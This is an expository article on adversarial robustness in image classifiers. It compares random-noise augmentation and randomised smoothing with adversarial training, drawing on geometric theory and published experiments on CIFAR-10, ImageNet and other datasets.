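# Limits of randomised smoothing and noise augmentation for adversarial robustness

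## Why random noise and chosen perturbations differ

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Most image classifiers lack it. A network may label photographs accurately, even under heavy random noise, yet switch its answer when an attacker makes a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known of the problem for more than a decade, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still count it as unsolved. Two of the simplest proposed remedies are to train the network on inputs with random noise added, or to combine its answers over many noisy copies of the input. How well these work depends on how random perturbations differ from chosen ones, and a classifier simple enough to analyse by hand shows most of the difference.

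### Classifiers, boundaries and robustness

An image classifier takes an image as a list of d numbers and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, d = 150,528 at the usual resolution of 224 by 224. Each image is a point in a d-dimensional space, which the classifier divides into one region per class. The regions meet at the decision boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their scores are equal.

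An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Its size is usually measured by its ℓ2 norm, which is its Euclidean length, or its ℓ∞ norm, which is its largest change to any one pixel value. The most common test on CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ∞ norm of up to 8/255, so every value may shift by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A perturbation that uses this whole allowance has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. By comparison, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

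The ideal measure of robustness is the share of test images for which no allowed perturbation fools the model. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a stated set of strong attacks and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share, called robust accuracy, is an upper bound on the ideal measure because a better attack may be found later. The usual test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The most robust model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for the same test has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

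Certified accuracy can understate a model's robustness, because it counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly and there is a proof that the prediction stays the same within a stated distance, the certified radius. A stronger attack cannot overturn such a proof. Cohen and colleagues recount that later attacks broke many defences that lacked one.

### Training against attacks, and three uses of randomness

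The high scores on the robustness leaderboards come from adversarial training. At each step, the training algorithm searches for the perturbation of an image, within the allowed size, that most raises the model's loss (the quantity that training tries to lower), usually by taking several small steps up the loss gradient. It then updates the network on the perturbed image under the original label. Paiton and colleagues find that this method flattens decision boundaries and pushes them away from the images. It also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Across the 186 models in Bunzel's comparison, the average drop relative to a normally trained network of the same or a similar design is 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

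Noise augmentation adds fresh random noise to each training input and keeps the label, with no need for an attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) draw a noise level σ at random between zero and a cap, then add Gaussian noise at that level. Each pixel value gets its own independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Other data augmentation trains on altered or generated copies of the data, such as cropped, mixed or synthetic images. The copy the network sees is chosen at random, but it need not contain noise. Both techniques are used only during training.

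Randomised smoothing adds noise at prediction time. To label an image, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies, runs an ordinary network, called the base classifier, on each one, and returns the most common class. The smoothed classifier is the ideal version of this vote, with infinitely many copies, which a finite sample estimates in practice. The base classifier must classify noisy images well for the vote to be right, so smoothing is usually combined with noise augmentation. Smoothing is attractive because a formula converts the vote share into a certified radius.

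### Average-case and worst-case sensitivity

How far a network's outputs move depends on the direction of a change to its input as well as the size of that change. For example, a toy network might have two inputs and two scores, one for "cat" and one for "dog". Near some input, raising the first value by one unit might raise the cat score by 5 and lower the dog score by 4, while raising the second value by one unit lowers the cat score by 4 and raises the dog score by 5. These numbers form the network's Jacobian at that input, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, whose rows are (5, −4) and (−4, 5).

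A step of length 0.1 that raises both inputs equally increases both scores by about 0.07 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A step of the same length that raises the first input and lowers the second equally increases the cat score by about 0.64 and decreases the dog score by the same amount. The output moves nine times as far, and all of that movement changes the gap that decides the label. These two stretch factors, 9 and 1, are the singular values of the Jacobian, and the two input directions are its singular vectors. For steps small enough that the Jacobian describes the network well, a step along the top singular vector changes the output most.

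The largest singular value, 9, is the spectral norm, and it gives the worst case. The average case depends on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which here is √82, or about 9.06. A random step of length r has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along each singular direction, so its root-mean-square effect is r times the Frobenius norm divided by √d.

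With two inputs, the typical effect of a random step is 6.4r and the worst case is 9r, so a random step typically does most of the damage that a chosen one can. If the toy network had another 3,070 inputs that it ignored, the typical effect would fall to 0.16r, but the worst case would still be 9r, about 55 times the typical effect.

Real networks are less extreme, but the same pattern appears outside classification. *JIVE* (2026), which studies image generators, attributes the weak effect of random perturbations to the rapid decay of the Jacobian's singular values, which leaves much of a random perturbation's energy in directions where the model barely responds. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applies the same algebra to networks that predict brain responses to images, and finds that the small perturbation with the strongest effect lies along the Jacobian's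 leading right singular vector.

### The linear case

The simplest two-class classifier, sign(w·x), multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Its boundary is a plane at right angles to the weight vector w. Only movement along w can change the label, so an attacker moves the image straight towards the plane. If the image is at distance m from the plane, this takes a perturbation of length m.

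The direction of Gaussian noise does not depend on where the plane is. Noise of length r spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over d perpendicular directions, and w is only one of them, so the noise typically moves the image about r/√d along w. To move the image by m along w, the noise needs a length of about m√d, which is 55 times the attacker's step on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on ImageNet.

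Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that an attacker matches the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, so all the small contributions add up, whereas random contributions mostly cancel.

The √d result comes from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). The theorem assumes a linear classifier with two classes, noise drawn uniformly from a sphere, perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm, and a small, fixed rate at which the noise may flip the label. If that rate is 1%, the tolerable noise length is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the boundary. √d describes how the gap grows with dimension, and the exact multiple depends on the accepted error rate. When the noise is √d times as long as the distance to the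 boundary, about 16% of noisy copies land on the wrong side. Holding errors to 1% requires noise 2.33 times shorter, which lowers the CIFAR-10 ratio from 55 to about 24. Ford and colleagues present the same case in reverse. If a linear model errs on 1% of CIFAR-10-sized inputs under noise of length 5.54, an error must exist at a distance of 0.23.

Measurements fit this closely. Fawzi and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on images scaled to length 1. For telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, the average adversarial perturbation had length 0.04, while the classifier tolerated random noise of length 0.94 at the 1% error rate, a ratio of about 24. For handwritten fours and fives, with 784 pixels, the figures were 0.08 and 0.97, a ratio of 12, which matches √784 divided by 2.33.

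Other kinds of noise change the multiple. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that the √d scaling holds for Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. If the noise is correlated, the multiple depends on how much of the noise's variance falls along w. They also show that when noise and attacks are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the gap depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. The gap is of order √d for a typical weight vector, but it vanishes for a classifier that uses only one pixel, because there are no effects from other pixels to add up.

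Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier leaves it unchanged. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so most noisy copies of an image fall on the same side of the plane as the original. The certified radius is the image's true distance m from the plane, which smoothing does not increase. Any gain from smoothing must therefore come from the curves and irregularities of a nonlinear base classifier, or from how training on noise has changed it.

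### From planes to networks

Deep networks have curved boundaries, but near a typical image the curvature is often mild enough for the linear calculation to hold. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove a version of the √d result for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are sufficiently flat. They also analyse a case between noise and attack, in which k perpendicular directions are chosen at random and the attacker picks the best perturbation that combines them. The theory predicts that this perturbation must be about √(d/k) times as long as the distance to the boundary. On four image networks, including two trained on ImageNet, the measured average stayed within 10% of the prediction even when k was one hundredth of d. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum length, which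 can still be hard to see on ImageNet images.

The flatness has limits, as Paiton and colleagues measured stronger curvature in the sets of directions that attacks find than in random ones. They also found that the boundary lies close to CIFAR-10 images in many mutually perpendicular directions, which counts against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated flukes.

Despite the ratio of √d, larger images would be no easier to attack if the distance m grew enough with d. In practice it does not seem to. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that for common architectures the vulnerability of a freshly initialised network rises as √d. In their experiments this dependence persists after training, though strong regularisation weakens it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that attacks get easier with dimension across several datasets,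 architectures and defences, but does not establish whether the geometry, the data or the networks are the cause.

Training on random noise may also help against chosen perturbations. In a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is proportional to the noise level σ at which the error rate reaches 1%. Ford and colleagues found that trained networks roughly follow the same rule, and that noise augmentation and adversarial training each improved both quantities on average. But noise augmentation did more for noise tolerance, and adversarial training did more for the distance to the nearest error. Random noise is spread over thousands of input directions and puts very little weight on any one of them, including the one an attacker would use, so a network may become steadier under noise without becoming as much steadier in its worst direction.

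## An experiment comparing random noise with attacks on four image datasets

If a decision boundary is nearly flat close to an image, random noise several times longer than a successful attack should almost never change the label. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues tested this image by image on four datasets in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). They also proved theorems to explain their results, and trained networks on noise to see whether this removed the vulnerability to attacks. They published a revised version under the same title in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2024.

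### How the test worked

Three of the datasets contain small images: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing, 28 by 28 pixels) and GTSRB (photographs of German road signs, 30 by 30 pixels). Sutton and colleagues split each one into two-class problems, such as cats against aeroplanes, and trained a separate small convolutional network for each pair of classes. CIFAR-10's ten classes give 45 pairs. They used only six of the road sign classes, picked because they look different from one another. For ImageNet, they tested two pretrained 1,000-class networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 images.

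The attack is very simple. For each correctly classified image, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves the image in that direction, trying 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all lengths are ℓ2 norms.) An image counts as susceptible if any of these lengths changes its predicted label, and the shortest one that does is its attack length. The upper limit is generous, since a perturbation of length 5 is nearly three times as long as one that changes every pixel value by 8/255, the maximum allowed in the standard CIFAR-10 test.

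For every susceptible image, they added 2,000 random perturbations, drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the image's own attack length. In thousands of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so nearly every perturbation was almost as long as the radius. An image counted as flipped by noise if even one of the 2,000 draws changed its label. This rule makes noise look more dangerous than a single random draw would be.

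### What the attacks and the noise did

The table gives results for test images. For the first three datasets, each figure is the median over pairs of consecutive classes (class 0 against class 1, class 1 against class 2, and so on). Figures in the noise columns are shares of the susceptible images.

| Dataset | Input values | Accuracy | Susceptible to attack | Flipped by noise, 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
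| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | near 0 | near 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | near 0 | near 0 | 1.4% |

On each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, random noise of the same length as the attack changed the classification of at most 0.26% of susceptible test images, meaning those the attack had caused to be misclassified.

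In one example, an attack of length 1.94, which changed no pixel value by more than 0.19, made the network classify a picture of a cat as an aeroplane. Of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long, 83 did the same. The attacked picture looks unchanged to a person, while the noisy copies are hard to make out, whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

The medians hide a wide spread. At ten times the attack length, the nine consecutive CIFAR-10 pairs fall into two groups, four of them between 6% and 17% and five between 41% and 45%. Over all 45 pairs the range is 5% to 59% and the median is 29%, so the headline figure of 41% is on the high side. Susceptibility to the attack is steadier, running from 70% to nearly 100% with a mean of 90%. (The paper's text gives a mean of 79.5%, which doesn't match its own pair-by-pair results.)

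Part of the spread comes from scaling the noise to the attack. For cats against deer, the average attack length is 0.44, and noise ten times as long has a standard deviation of about 0.08 per pixel value. This noise flipped 7% of the susceptible images. For horses against ships, the average attack length is 1.41, and noise ten times as long has a standard deviation of about 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. This noise flipped 44% of the susceptible images, but it also destroys much of the picture, so some of those flips may have little to do with the nearby boundary that the attack found.

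### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

The first theorem in the paper covers a single image at distance ε from a flat boundary. Suppose the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image, with δ larger than ε. The draws that change the label are the ones in the cap of the ball that sticks out beyond the boundary. That cap fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²), centred on the point of the boundary nearest the image. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the chance that a draw changes the label is at most

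½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

When the noise is five times as long as the distance, the bracket is 0.96, but the exponent for CIFAR-10 is 1,536, so the bound is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At ten times the distance, the bracket is 0.99 and the bound is about 10⁻⁷, so 2,000 draws would have at most a 0.02% chance of including one that crosses. But in the experiment, 41% of images had at least one.

Most of this discrepancy probably comes from the attack. The theorem uses the true distance to the boundary, but a one-direction attack gives only an upper bound on that distance, since another direction may reach the boundary sooner. If the true distance is a third of the attack length, noise ten times as long as the attack is thirty times as long as the distance, and the bound rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 0.09 per draw. With 2,000 draws, a much smaller error is enough for an image to count as flipped. If the attack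 is 1.7 times longer than necessary, roughly one draw in 2,000 crosses a flat boundary. A flat boundary at a distance of about 0.6 would produce the cat's 83 flips, compared with an attack length of 1.94.

Curvature also matters, because a boundary that bends towards the image puts more of the noise ball on the wrong side. Noise ten times as long as the attack reaches well beyond the region where a flat approximation is likely to hold. Sutton and colleagues extend their bounds to boundaries that undulate around a plane, but the guarantee weakens as the slopes get steeper.

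On ImageNet the mismatch is even larger in proportion. The bound at ten times the distance is around 10⁻³²⁹, yet 2.5% of susceptible images flipped for ResNet50. A flat boundary could explain those images only if their attacks were about twelve times as long as needed to reach it. This may be plausible because the attack moved in steps of about 0.02, so even an image almost touching the boundary got an attack length of 0.02.

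The theorem therefore explains why noise is so weak, but it predicts the measured rates poorly. It still shows that random testing is a hopeless way to look for adversarial examples. If a boundary is flat at the measured distance, a tester using noise five times as long would need more than 10²⁷ draws to expect a single failure. Sutton and colleagues extend this argument, more contentiously, to methods that certify robustness with random noise.

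The noise results can't establish their further conclusion that the boundary comes close to an image in only one or a few directions. Suppose that flat pieces of boundary lay at distance ε in all 3,072 perpendicular directions. The chance of crossing at least one of them would be at most 3,072 times the chance of crossing a particular one. Even for noise five times as long as ε, that upper limit is below 10⁻²⁴. Noise would therefore look harmless whether the boundary was close in a few directions or in thousands. Paiton and colleagues did find the boundary close to CIFAR-10 images in many directions.

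### How a margin hides the weakness

A bound for one image does not explain why most images in a dataset should be both correctly classified and easy to attack. To explain this, Sutton and colleagues use a model with two classes, each filling a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between them. For small ε the balls overlap almost completely, and in two or three dimensions the classifier would be little better than guessing.

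In high dimensions, the boundary separates the classes almost perfectly. Almost all of a ball's volume lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of any flat slice through its centre, so almost every point in a class is about ε from the boundary, on the correct side. The overlap between the classes looks large but contains hardly any of the data.

For example, take ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, with points spread evenly through each ball. By the paper's bounds:

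- The classifier gets at most about one point in ten million wrong.
- A well-chosen perturbation of length 0.2 can flip all but about one point in ten million.
- A random perturbation of length 0.2 produces an error with probability at most about 2 in 100,000.

An attacker can easily find the right perturbation because the gradient of the loss points directly towards the boundary. A perturbation that pushes one point 0.2 past the boundary also flips the classification of almost every other point in the same class, which may explain the "universal" perturbations found in real networks.

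An older explanation of adversarial examples is that networks have very large Jacobians and so amplify small changes. In the two-balls model, small changes can alter the classification even if the classifier isn't steep anywhere, because the data lie close to the boundary compared with the size of the space they occupy. Accuracy doesn't suffer because the data are on the correct side. Vulnerability can therefore arise without steepness, though steepness may still be a cause in real networks.

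Sutton and colleagues also give a counterexample in which noise does reveal the weakness. Each class fills half a ball, with the flat faces towards each other and the boundary between them. If the faces touch, the classifier still makes no errors, but there is no margin between the classes. Points of both classes typically lie at distances of order 1/√d from the boundary, and noise of length δ moves a point by about δ/√d perpendicular to the boundary, which is the same order of magnitude. In high dimensions, noise as long as the radius of the balls makes the classifier misclassify about a quarter of the points, and noise a tenth as long about 3%, and these rates do not fall as more dimensions are added.

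If the faces are a fixed distance apart, however small, the chance of a flip again falls exponentially with d. A margin that does not shrink with dimension therefore makes a classifier steady under noise, but it also prevents noise from revealing how close the boundary is. A robust classifier and a fragile one with a small margin would both do well in a noise test.

### Larger images

Real images could behave like either the full balls or the touching half-balls, depending on how the distance to the boundary changes as images get larger. Sutton and colleagues suggest that higher dimension explains why noise did so little on ImageNet, but their ImageNet networks also differ from the small ones in design, training and number of classes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by changing only the resolution of the same pictures.

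The study shrank three collections of high-resolution images (vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by generator) to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each collection and size, it trained four architectures in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG-compressed inputs, and with denoised inputs. It attacked each of the resulting 192 networks with an iterative method and recorded the distortion that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, this distortion for the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on the food pictures and more than twentyfold on the generated ones.

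That distortion is a mean squared error per pixel value, and the number of values grew 39-fold over the same range. Although the attacks became fainter at each pixel, their total length grew. For the food images, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every image size, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to about 5.2.

This is closer to the case with a margin. For a flat boundary, the chance that noise of a fixed strength per pixel crosses it depends only on the ℓ2 distance, so at larger sizes the same noise should flip fewer food images while the attacker's change gets harder to see. The pattern isn't universal, because for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the generated pictures, the length fell from about 0.29 to 0.16. The study did not add random noise to its images, so the growing gap is inferred from the geometry.

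The study's other finding on geometry is a problem for theories that model a class as a smooth cloud filling a large region. The study measured the volume of the smallest box that contained each class and was aligned with the data's main axes, and wrote it as e^(−λd), where d is the number of input values. Even with λ fixed, this volume would shrink exponentially as d grows, but λ also rose. For the seed pictures, its average went from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. Some well-known proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable require the data to be spread out, and they no longer guarantee anything when the volumes are this small.

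The same problem probably affects the two-balls model. Its bounds include a factor for how much denser the data may be than if they were spread evenly, and this factor becomes exponentially large when the data occupy an exponentially small volume. The theorem about a single image avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label needs a surprisingly small increase in perturbation size. On average across target classes, such an attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the distortion of one that accepts any wrong label, which means a perturbation about 1.5 to 2 times as long. On the seed and food pictures, this ratio was lower at 400 pixels than at 64.

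### Training the networks on noise

Sutton and colleagues also tried noise augmentation on the nine consecutive CIFAR-10 pairs. In some runs, they added to each pixel value a random number between −a and a, with a equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, so that the noise filled a cube. In others, they drew the noise from balls of radius 3.2, 16 and 32, which give perturbations about as long as those from the three cubes. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the largest setting almost completely obscures the image.

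These are the averages over the nine pairs, on test images:

| Training noise | Accuracy | Susceptible to attack | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Cube, a = 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Ball, radius 3.2 | 93% | 96% | 0.51 |
| Cube, a = 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| Ball, radius 16 | 88% | 93% | 0.87 |
| Cube, a = 1.0 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |
| Ball, radius 32 | 85% | 91% | 0.99 |

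The shape of the noise made almost no difference. Stronger noise lowered average accuracy by up to nine points, and average susceptibility never fell below its starting level. Susceptibility changed much more for individual pairs, rising for some and falling for others. With the largest cube, susceptibility on ships against trucks fell from 78% to 62%, but accuracy on that pair dropped from 96% to 75%. On automobiles against birds, susceptibility rose from 86% to 99%.

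Among the noise-trained networks, the average attack length increases with the strength of the noise, but Sutton and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. They attack only images that the network classifies correctly, so a fall in accuracy changes which images are included. The images that drop out are likely to be the ones nearest the boundary, which had the shortest attacks. Losing them raises the average even if the boundary hasn't moved away from any of the others. Going from 93% to 84% accuracy removes about a tenth of the images. If all of these had attack lengths near zero, the average would rise from 0.91 to about 1.0, which would account for the entire difference between no noise and the strongest noise.

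The drop to 0.51 under mild noise needs another explanation, because accuracy barely changed there. It is also hard to reconcile with Ford and colleagues' finding that noise augmentation increased the average distance to the nearest error. The mild noise may have smoothed the loss, so that a single gradient pointed more directly towards the nearest boundary and a shorter attack could reach it. The measured attack length could then have fallen even if the boundary stayed where it was or moved farther away. An iterative attack would help to test this.

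Susceptibility is also a coarse measure because it counts any successful attack up to length 5. A network's distance from the decision boundary could double and its susceptibility could still be about 90%. The runs are good evidence that noise augmentation does not remove the weakness, but they don't reliably show how much it helps.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fills some of the gap with a much larger comparison and stronger tests. It compared 13 training methods across 229 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures. It tested each network with four standard attacks and estimated its probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations within a given size that leave the prediction correct. The methods include training on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise (Laplace noise has more extreme values than Gaussian), and methods that draw random perturbations and concentrate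 on those with the highest loss.

In most cases adversarial training did better than the methods aimed at random perturbations, on both the attack test and the random-noise test. The methods aimed at random perturbations kept higher accuracy on clean images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but were less robust to attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also gives robustness to noise, but that training against noise does not generally give robustness to attacks. A possible geometric explanation is that moving the nearest part of the decision boundary away also leaves more room for noise, whereas even the worst of a set of random draws hardly ever points towards that part.

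## Training on noisy, transformed and generated images

Noise augmentation changes the loss that training minimises, and a short calculation gives the change when the noise is weak. Comparing this change with how much an attacker can raise the same loss shows why noise training still leaves models so vulnerable.

### What noise adds to the loss

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, did this calculation for squared loss, the squared distance between a network's outputs f(x) and their targets t. Suppose every input value receives independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and call the whole noise vector ξ. The outputs move by about Jξ, where J is the Jacobian, plus a smaller amount that depends on how the network curves. Averaging the new squared distance over many draws cancels every term that contains ξ only once, since positive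 and negative draws balance. To order σ², this leaves

‖f(x) − t‖² + σ²F² + σ² Σₖ (fₖ(x) − tₖ) Δfₖ(x).

Here ‖f(x) − t‖² is the loss on the clean input. F is the Frobenius norm of J, so σ²F² is the average squared distance the noise moves the outputs. The last term multiplies the error in each output k by Δfₖ, the sum of that output's second derivatives with respect to the inputs.

Bishop showed that the last term is negligible at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the best output for each input is within order σ² of the average of its targets. The average error for each input is therefore of order σ², and multiplying it by the σ² in front makes the whole term of order σ⁴. Training with weak noise is then equivalent to training on clean inputs with σ²F² added as a penalty. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a family of penalties that favour smooth functions.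 *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) describes noise injection in the same terms.

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For any smooth loss L that depends on the network's raw scores z, the same expansion gives an average increase of

(σ²/2) [ tr(JᵀHJ) + Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) Δzₖ ],

where J is now the Jacobian of the scores, H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to them, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For squared loss, H is twice the identity matrix and the formula gives σ²F² again. For cross-entropy with two classes, tr(JᵀHJ) equals p(1 − p)‖∇g‖², where p is the probability of the correct class and g is the gap between the two scores. Bishop derived an equivalent penalty, written in terms of probabilities, and showed that the curvature term again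 drops out at the minimum.

The factor p(1 − p) weakens the penalty on images that the network classifies confidently. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 99%, and about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without making its scores less sensitive to the input.

These formulas assume weak noise, but experiments often use a σ of 0.1 or more on pixel values between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.1 gives a noise vector with a length of about 5.5, long enough to cross many bends in the function the network computes. At those strengths, the formulas are a guide to what training with noise favours, but the exact penalty will differ.

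### Misdirection and weakness

An attacker who can change the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε can move the outputs by up to εS, to first order, where S is the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian. If the network already fits its targets, the strongest such attack raises the squared loss by ε²S², while random noise with standard deviation σ in each input coordinate raises it by σ²F² on average, where F is the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. Training on noise might fail to reduce the loss from the attack because it penalises sensitivity in the wrong directions (misdirection), or because it penalises sensitivity in the right directions too weakly (weakness).

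Misdirection is easiest to see in a network that turns one image into another. Suppose both images have 1,000 values, and the Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. F² is then 100 + 999 = 1,099. If training halves the 999 small singular values, F² falls to about 350, but the largest singular value, which sets the worst case, is still 10. If training halves the large one instead, F² falls only to 1,024, although the attacker's maximum squared effect drops by three quarters. The noise penalty therefore falls about ten times as much for the change that leaves the worst-case attack equally strong.

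Training need not do this, though. The singular values enter the penalty as squares, so a given reduction lowers the penalty most when applied to the largest one. The outcome depends on which directions the task allows the network to damp. A deblurring network, for example, must amplify the fine detail that the blur suppressed, which limits how far it can reduce its sensitivity to that detail.

*Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) compares noise augmentation with adversarial training on tasks of this kind. Each task is to recover a signal x from a measurement y = Ax + z, where A is a known matrix and z is random noise. An attacker may add any perturbation with ℓ2 norm up to ε to the measurement, and the squared reconstruction error measures the damage.

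For denoising, A is the identity matrix. Krainovic and colleagues assumed that the signals lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. They proved that, when d is large, the linear method with the lowest worst-case error projects the measurement onto the subspace and then shrinks it towards zero. Ordinary training with Gaussian noise at the right level finds the same method. Misdirection is not a problem here because the method responds equally to every direction in the subspace and ignores directions outside it.

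When A has unequal singular values, the two kinds of training generally lead to different methods. In a simulation with singular values that decreased linearly, noise augmentation had a slightly higher worst-case error than the best linear method. Krainovic and colleagues support their formula for that best method with simulations but have not proved it. They then trained U-nets, a common convolutional design for image-to-image tasks. For denoising photographs, noise augmentation was as robust as adversarial training and took no more computation than ordinary training. For deblurring, and for reconstructing knee scans from a quarter of the usual MRI measurements, it made the networks much more robust but did not match adversarial training. Misdirection may explain the difference, though the U-net experiments did not isolate it.

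Their formula for the right noise level can require training noise much larger than the attack. Suppose the signal has an average squared length of 1, the measurement noise has a squared length of 0.16 inside the subspace, and the attacker has ε = 0.3, so that ε² = 0.09. The formula then gives training noise with a squared length of about 0.15 inside the subspace, not much more than the attack's 0.09. But random noise spreads over all n dimensions, so if the subspace makes up 1% of them, the total squared length has to be about 15, which makes the training noise about 13 times as long as the attack.

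In classifiers, the penalty's weakness is the larger problem. A ten-class network has ten outputs, so its Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values, and F² lies between S² and 10S². Training could still cut F² by up to 90% by shrinking only the nine smaller singular values, but any further reduction would have to come from the largest, S. The penalty therefore cannot miss the attacker's direction as it can with a thousand outputs.

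The noise penalty is very small, however. Noise of total length ε has σ² = ε²/d, where d is the number of input values, so its penalty is ε²F²/d. The attacker's ε²S² is larger by a factor of at least d/10, or about 307 on CIFAR-10, and by a factor of about d, or 3,072, if a single singular value dominates. For a 1,000-class ImageNet network, the factor is at least about 151 by the same argument.

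In theory, stronger noise can make up the difference. For σ²F² to match ε²S², σ has to be between ε/√10 and ε. A common CIFAR-10 test allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5, which would require a σ between 0.16 and 0.5. The usual ℓ∞ test allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, which would require a σ between 0.55 and 1.74, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Noise that strong hides most of the picture, and Sutton and colleagues' heaviest training noise reduced accuracy without making networks less susceptible on average. Designers can instead penalise the Jacobian directly, as heavily as needed, without degrading the images.

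### Gaussian noise against strong attacks

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, trained networks with Gaussian noise alone on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The white-box attack took 40 steps using the network's own gradients. The black-box attack computed perturbations on a different, normally trained network and applied them to the noise-trained one. The white-box column gives the lower result from two versions of the attack.

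| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 99.4% | 1.1% | 80.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 11.8% | 89.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.7 | 99.1% | 13.7% | 89.1% |
| Noise, σ = 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.9% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.8% |

Noise augmentation does almost as well as adversarial training in the black-box column, but most of its protection disappears once the attacker uses the target network's own gradients. Perturbations built for another network are partly misaligned with the target's sensitive directions, so they act somewhat more like noise. The loss of protection under direct attack is expected from the calculation above, since a change of 0.3 to each of 784 pixels has an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, and matching it would take a σ of at least 2.7.

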